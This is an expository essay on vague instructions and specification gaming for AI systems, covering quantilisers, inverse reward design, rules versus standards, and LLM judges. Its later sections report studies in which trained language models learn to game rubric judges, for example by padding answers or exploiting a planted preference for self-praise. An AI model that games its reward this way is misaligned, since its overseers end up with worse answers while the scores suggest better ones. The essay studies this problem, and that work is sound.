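*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a program that turns written rules for coding agents into automatic checks and applies unclear rules strictly. For example, a developer who writes "Use pnpm", naming a program for installing software packages, might mean only that agents should not use npm, its best-known rival. ContextCov blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project. Blocking all three also shuts off the nearest unblocked strategy, since an agent that can't use npm would otherwise turn to yarn.

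Sharma argues that wrongly blocking an action is better than wrongly permitting one, because a developer notices a blocked action and can add an exception, while wrongly permitted actions accumulate unnoticed. The checks are ordinary code, so the developer can read them to see how the program interprets a phrase before that interpretation has any effect. For the pit, strict reading gives 3 metres, the same as the supervaluationist rule, but also lets the manager relax the figure.

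On 300 programming tasks, agents finished with no violations in 88.3% of cases with ContextCov's checks, compared with 67.0% when they only had the rules to read. They also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3% against 53.0%. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and found that about one in six was a false alarm. In one project with six tasks, agents solved three without the checks and none with them, although six tasks are too few to prove much.

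These results support automatic checks more than strict reading. Sharma did not compare strict checks with lenient ones, and measured compliance using ContextCov's own checks, which the agents using it had up to five rounds to satisfy. ContextCov is also less strict with the rules most like "keep away from the pit". When a rule needs judgment about what the code is for, a language model reviews the change and gives a warning, but the agent may carry on. Sharma chose this to avoid false alarms in uncertain cases, which is reasonable, but it means the strict policy mostly covers rules whose scope is unclear, not rules with borderline cases.

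### Inverse reward design

Every method so far assumes that distance is measured from the right place. In the 20-metre trench example, the engineer measures from the centre, so a robot that drives across the trench 4 metres from its centre counts as "away" on every cut-off from 1 to 3 metres. The route therefore carries no risk under the expected-cost rule, and the supervaluationist rule permits it. Adding a 36-centimetre margin or using separate entry and exit thresholds doesn't change the result. Strict reading helps only if it also applies to where distance is measured from. Asking can help too, if the robot thinks to ask whether to measure from the centre or the edge.

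Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer a method that can deal with both faults. The robot treats the objective it was given as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and asks which other objectives would have looked just as good in the places where the engineer tested it. In their model, the chance that an engineer writes a particular objective is proportional to

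e^(β × average true score of the behaviour it produces in the test settings),

where the true score is the one the engineer really cares about. Here β stands for how skilled the engineer is at writing objectives. The robot works backwards from the objective it received to the likely true ones, and then plans for the worst of them.

Suppose the engineer wrote "2 metres" but tested the robot only in yards where the direct route passed 4 metres or more from any pit. Every cut-off up to 4 metres would have produced the same straight path there, so the robot can't tell them apart and passes at 4 metres. That adds 1.22 metres to the trip. A 5-metre cut-off is less likely, because the engineer would have seen the robot come closer than that during testing.

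Now suppose all the test pits were round holes 2 metres across. "3 metres from the centre" and "2 metres from the edge" then describe the same circle, and the engineer could have meant either. At the trench, the two rules set different boundaries, so a cautious robot takes a route that satisfies both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested close equivalents of these cases in a simulated grid of grass, dirt and targets. In one, the real setting contained lava, which the designer had never considered. In the other, two sensors had always agreed during testing, but in the new setting one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. In both cases, a robot that took its objective literally could drive onto the lava. The robot that reasoned about the designer reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each kind of ground. It also did well with raw sensor data, but much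 less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into one of the familiar types.

The method makes the robot avoid anything new, including good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the method well. The objectives the robot considers must also include the true one, or something close to it. If none of them includes distance from the edge, the robot cannot infer that this distance matters.

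They also found that the robot benefits only if it plans cautiously. If it plans for the average of the likely objectives, it behaves as if that average were certain. The expected-cost rule with a fixed *H* does the same, which is why it could match a graded penalty exactly. A problem with planning for the worst case is that the robot's choice depends on what it compares each plan with. If it compares each plan with staying where it is, it may stay there whenever it is very unsure. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) instead tries lowering each position's score according to how much that score varies across the likely objectives.

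### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser deals with both faults by limiting how hard the robot optimises. The engineer collects examples of ordinary behaviour, such as a thousand crossings by human drivers, and ranks them by the objective. The robot then copies a crossing chosen at random from the best tenth. It gets a shorter trip than a typical driver, but doesn't search for the shortest one possible. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

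A quantiliser that draws from the best tenth can't choose any action more than ten times as often as the drivers did, so its expected harm is at most ten times theirs. For the best hundredth, the factor is a hundred. This bound holds for any error in the objective, including measuring the wrong thing.

Suppose one human crossing in 1,000 passes recklessly close to the pit, and that these crossings are also the shortest. A maximiser that picks from the same records chooses a reckless crossing every time. The quantiliser chooses one on 1 trip in 100, which is far less often than the maximiser but ten times as often as the human drivers. The pit is an unfavourable case for the quantiliser because passing closer to it makes the trip both shorter and more dangerous. Over a year of daily crossings, the chance of at least one reckless pass is about 97% for the quantiliser, compared with 31% for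 the human drivers. Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and repeated crossings are one way in which small risks add up.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on three tasks whose objectives measured the wrong quantity. In one, a car between two hills was meant to drive to a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so an ordinary learner parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilisers beat the ordinary learners in all three tasks. One quantiliser did much better than imitation of people on a hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and on a pinball game. Carey also proved that the guarantee is useful only if the objective never underrates good behaviour by more than a fixed amount. Otherwise, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better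 guarantee.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moved around a grid with good squares worth 0.9 and one faulty square where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. An ordinary learner spent almost all its time on the faulty square, while quantilising helped the agent avoid it.

How well a quantiliser works depends on the behaviour it starts from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example of a related method, which draws several outputs and keeps the one that scores best. The true value was 0.31 with no selection. With one faulty score, mild selection raised it to about 0.68 before heavy selection pushed it towards 0.10. With another, which was wrong about an output that ordinary behaviour could easily produce, selection lowered the true value from the start. If the yard's drivers often cut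 across soft ground beside the pit, and the objective counts only distance, a quantiliser will copy that habit and make it more common.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges that optimising less hard would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it limits an agent's planning everywhere, not just where the objective is wrong. That may be true of a general-purpose agent, but in the yard even a driver who stays 5 metres from the pit's centre adds only 13% to the straight route, so an agent that copied careful drivers would lose little performance.

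## Leaving the term vague and judging afterwards

The manager could leave the instruction as "keep away from the pit" without giving a number. After each trip, somebody would look at the route and decide whether the driver had complied.

Lawyers call a vague instruction a standard when a judge decides after the event what it required. "Stay 3 metres from the pit" is a rule, because its author set the distance in advance. The aviation requirement to stay "well clear" of other aircraft worked as a standard for decades, until the designers of unmanned aircraft needed a precise definition to test their equipment against.

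Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. A standard usually takes more work to use, because each driver and whoever judges them must work out what it requires. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to survey the ground and set a distance, while the manager needs 10 minutes to judge each trip without one. If checking a number takes no time, the two approaches take the same total time after 240 trips. A yard with only a few trips a year should therefore keep the vague phrase, while a busy one should do the survey.

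Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than people who must guess what a judge will later decide. He treats the level of detail as a separate choice. A rule can be crude (3 metres everywhere) or detailed (3 metres on gravel and 5 on mud). If drivers complain that 3 metres is too strict on dry ground, the manager may need a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

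### What people do at a published limit

A rule also lets people work out exactly how little they must do to comply. In July 2009, California began requiring ocean-going ships to burn cleaner, more expensive fuel within 24 nautical miles (44 km) of the coast. The usual shipping lanes ran inside this zone, between the Channel Islands and the shore. Ships began going around the outside of the islands instead, through an area where the US Navy tests missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clean-fuel ship zone is widened* (2011). Roosevelt reported in *California Air Board Expands Clean-Fuel Shipping Zone* that more than half of the ships serving Los Angeles and Long Beach were avoiding the usual lanes.

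Very few of the ships broke the rule. Colgate University's account of research on the zone puts the violations inspectors found at around 5%, including small ones. The Santa Barbara County Air Pollution Control District says most ships went back to the old route after fuel rules began to apply out to 200 nautical miles in 2012. This change is good evidence that they were responding to the limit. The figures don't show how close to the line the ships sailed.

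Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and firms crowd just below that size, with many at 49 and few at exactly 50. Using data for 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% variable tax on labour would. Some of the crowding may be due to under-reporting. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, points out that firms have a reason to under-report their size, so a firm that declares 49 employees may have more.

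### Lipman's puzzle

Avoiding this kind of behaviour seems a good reason to speak vaguely, but people also speak vaguely to friends who have no wish to exploit them, and economists have had trouble explaining why. The full abstract of Lipman's *Why is Language Vague?* (2025), first drafted in 1999, is "I don't know." Lipman asks why we don't simply define "tall" as over 6 foot 2 (188 cm), with other figures for babies and basketball players.

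In his model, a speaker sees a person's height and chooses one of a limited number of words. A listener hears the word and acts, and both want the same result. The speaker is vague if they sometimes call people of a given height "tall" and sometimes "short". If one word leads to better results for that height, the speaker should always use it, and if both do equally well, the speaker loses nothing by always using the same one. So for any vague way of using the words, some precise way does at least as well.

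Suppose you have to pick up Mr X at an airport where two other people are waiting, and your friend can describe him in only one word. Lipman shows that your friend should say "tall" if Mr X is above the median height and "short" otherwise, and that you should approach the tallest or shortest of the three accordingly. If all heights are equally likely, you find him on the first try 58.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% if you guess.

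Lipman answers the obvious defences of vagueness. If the speaker can't see the exact height, they can apply a sharp cut-off to their impression of it. If "tall" depends on the context, each context can have its own cut-off. Even if all those cut-offs are hard to remember, someone still has to show that vague meanings are easier. Some philosophers say we learn words from clear examples and never see the boundary, but for height we could look up the cut-off in a dictionary and check it with a tape measure.

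He thinks that vagueness is useful and that the models leave something out, and he suggests three possible explanations. Vague words may take less effort to choose and understand. People may have only a vague view of the world, so they have nothing more precise to report. Or they may expect situations they can't foresee, which is why contracts require "appropriate care" or action "with all due speed".

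The last suggestion matters most for the pit. A manager who writes "3 metres" probably hasn't considered that a burst pipe could soften the ground 5 metres out. If the manager writes "keep away" instead, a judge can take the pipe into account afterwards.

In a postscript, Lipman discusses Égré and Spector's newer proposal that vague words help speakers convey how uncertain they are. He replies that a speaker could do at least as well by sorting their beliefs into exact classes and naming the class, unless that is harder. He considers the question still open.

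His proof also assumes that the speaker and the listener have the same goal. A robot that loses points for travel has a slightly different goal from the manager's, so withholding information may help in that case.

### Deliberately opaque incentives

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy is beneficial.

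Suppose the manager hires a contractor to make the pit safe, which requires mending the fence and draining the soft ground. One job takes the contractor more effort, and only the contractor knows which. The manager wants both done, because a good fence is not much use on collapsing ground.

If the manager publishes a formula that pays the same for both jobs, the contractor does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder job, in exact proportion to its extra cost, would make both worthwhile, but the manager doesn't know which job the contractor finds harder. Offering a choice of formulas doesn't help, because the contractor picks the formula that pays more for the job they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published formulas of this simple kind gets both types of contractor to do both jobs.

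Instead, the manager can announce two formulas and toss a coin to choose between them, revealing the result only after the work. The first is

pay = fixed sum + β × fence result + *k*β × drainage result,

and the second swaps the two results. Here β sets how strongly pay depends on results, and *k* is less than 1, so whichever job the coin favours pays more. A contractor who works only on the fence is gambling on the coin. One who divides their effort equally can expect the same pay either way. A contractor who dislikes risk therefore does more of the harder job than the formulas alone would justify.

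As long as the contractor does some of each, the difference between the two efforts is

ln[(λ − *k*) ÷ (1 − λ*k*)] ÷ [*r*β(1 − *k*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm, λ is how many times as costly the harder job is and *r* measures the dislike of risk. Take a harder job that costs 20% more, with *k* = 0 and β = 1. If *r* is 4, the contractor puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier job and 0.19 into the harder one. If *r* is 1, the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about 0.4, the contractor ignores the harder job altogether.

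The manager has to pay the contractor extra for bearing the risk, so secrecy isn't always worth it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better if any of these holds:

- The manager knows which job the contractor finds harder.
- The contractor finds both equally hard, and the errors in measuring the two results are not perfectly correlated.
- The contractor doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both jobs.
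- The manager's wish for balance is no stronger than the contractor's preference for the easier job.

They also prove that the coin toss, with well-chosen weights, beats every published formula in three settings. In the first, the contractor has a real but small hidden preference. In the second, the contractor strongly dislikes risk and the manager can measure results accurately. In the third, the measurement errors are small or nearly always go in the same direction, so the manager loses little by weighting one result more than the other.

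This only partly supports using vague words, because both formulas are exact and the contractor knows both. The manager still has to measure everything that matters, so a coin toss between them doesn't correct the error of measuring the wrong quantity.

The scheme also relies on the agent being risk-averse, and a program that maximises its average reward is not. It would treat the two formulas as one formula with averaged weights and do only the easier job. If the engineer hid a cut-off for "away" between 1 and 3 metres from the pit's centre, such a robot would take the expected-cost path described earlier. When *H* = 1, it would pass 2.47 metres from the centre, farther than it would if the cut-off were given as 2 metres.

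But the cut-off has to stay secret. Suppose it never changes and the robot is told after every trip whether it passed. By trying the middle of the remaining range each time, the robot can locate the cut-off to within a centimetre in eight trips.

### Objections to judging afterwards

A driver who loses their job for passing 2.5 metres from the pit could fairly complain that nobody warned them. US constitutional law recognises this complaint. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) explains that a criminal statute may be void if it is so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it means.

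One reply is that some uncertainty makes people careful. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that a little legal "fog" can improve even traffic law. She points to evidence that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents on some streets where planners have removed markings and signs. But this care can be wasteful, since a driver who fears the manager's verdict may take a much longer route than the manager would have asked for.

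The manager could also publish past verdicts, roughly as courts do, so that later drivers know what to expect. But each published verdict narrows the range in which the boundary might lie, and after enough of them the standard works much like a rule with a sharp boundary.

It matters less whether penalizing a robot without warning is fair. But the manager still has to know in advance where the robot will go, and can't learn that from an instruction whose meaning is decided only after the trip.

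Judges also disagree. Dong and colleagues measure this by asking several people whether an instruction allows a case. If *p* is the share who say yes, the disagreement score is 4*p*(1 − *p*). If ten managers all accept a route 5 metres from the pit, the score is 0. If they split eight to two over a route at 3 metres, it is 0.64, and if they split evenly at 2 metres, it is 1, the maximum. The instruction's overall score is the average over all cases. An engineer could use the scores for individual cases to see where drivers most need a number and where "keep away" is already clear enough.

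Dong and colleagues also cite Clifford and colleagues, who found that interpreters applying the same set of written principles for AI systems agreed only 73% of the time.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model can review every route in the yard cheaply, which removes much of the cost that Kaplow counted against standards. But using one can also hide the fact that applying the vague term requires judgment.

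Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model giving a single reading of a vague or ambiguous term that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion people would normally have. In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show.

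People and institutions settle unclear terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why they think models are different. The same model answers a very large number of people, so any habit it has spreads widely. Users tend to accept its reply as final, though they might have argued with a colleague's. A model's verdict also usually comes without the stated reasons, named judge and chance to appeal that a court provides. Their argument is conceptual, and their examples show that such cases happen but not how often.

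If a model labels a vehicle at 2.1 metres as having "kept away", the manager may never learn that the case was doubtful. The engineer could add a third label, "borderline", and send routes with that label to the manager, but someone would still have to decide where the borderline zone begins.

AI developers have built the same delegation into training. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to general written principles, such as choosing what is "less risky for humanity in the long run". These principles are standards, and the model that has to obey them also decides what they mean. A study by He and colleagues gave Anthropic's principles to a panel of judge models. In 85% of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what benefits humanity. The researchers propose rewriting such principles until the judges agree, or restricting how judges may interpret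 them, which moves the principles closer to rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about these scenarios, so agreement among models could give a false impression that only one reading is correct.

Agreement among judges can also help a program game the objective, because the more consistently they draw the line, the easier it is for the program to learn where the line is.

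### Training against a judge's verdicts

Many developers now train language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice. They write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second model judges which criteria each answer meets. The first model then learns to meet more of them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked the verdicts of two such judges against a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria each judge had just begun to accept and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

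| Judge used in training | Subject | New acceptances that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with claims they never made, or accepted something that was on topic but wasn't what the criterion asked for. All three come from applying words too loosely. But the panel's unanimous rejections suggest that most of these cases were clear failures rather than borderline, so the mistakes are not quite slack.

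A better judge didn't solve everything. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. The result still looks much like a wrong-quantity error, which stricter judging would not remove.

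A further experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge's preference without being told about it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a judge so that it gave extra reward for features such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the preference in six of eight settings, after only 68 training steps in one and 478 in another. It tended to do so sooner when the favoured feature already appeared often in good answers. A model trained with a judge that rewarded self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 47.4 after training with the same judge without that preference.

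None of these programs was judged on distances, but the same process should apply to the pit. Suppose a model judges whether each route "keeps away", and it accepts routes at 2.1 metres and rejects those at 1.9. Nobody chose 2 metres, and the model might answer, if asked, that it has no cut-off. A robot trained on these verdicts and penalised for distance travelled should still learn to pass the pit at about 2 metres, as it would under a written 2-metre rule. The engineer may be worse off than with the written rule, because there is no figure to look up and correct.

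Hiding parts of the rubric helps somewhat. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. This resembles the manager's coin toss, but the training method isn't risk-averse, so the effect must have another cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that hiding criteria makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on a single criterion. In their science test, the score from a stronger judge peaked and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with about 30% of the criteria hidden, and 16.4 with about half hidden. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, which can be combined with hiding criteria.

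The engineer can also keep a second judge whose verdicts never enter the training, as the researchers did to measure the damage. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's fall, training should stop. The second judge can be a person, since it needs to see only a sample of routes. Keeping it out of the training is harder than it sounds, because an engineer who trains twenty robots and keeps the one the second judge rates highest has started to select for that judge's cut-off too.
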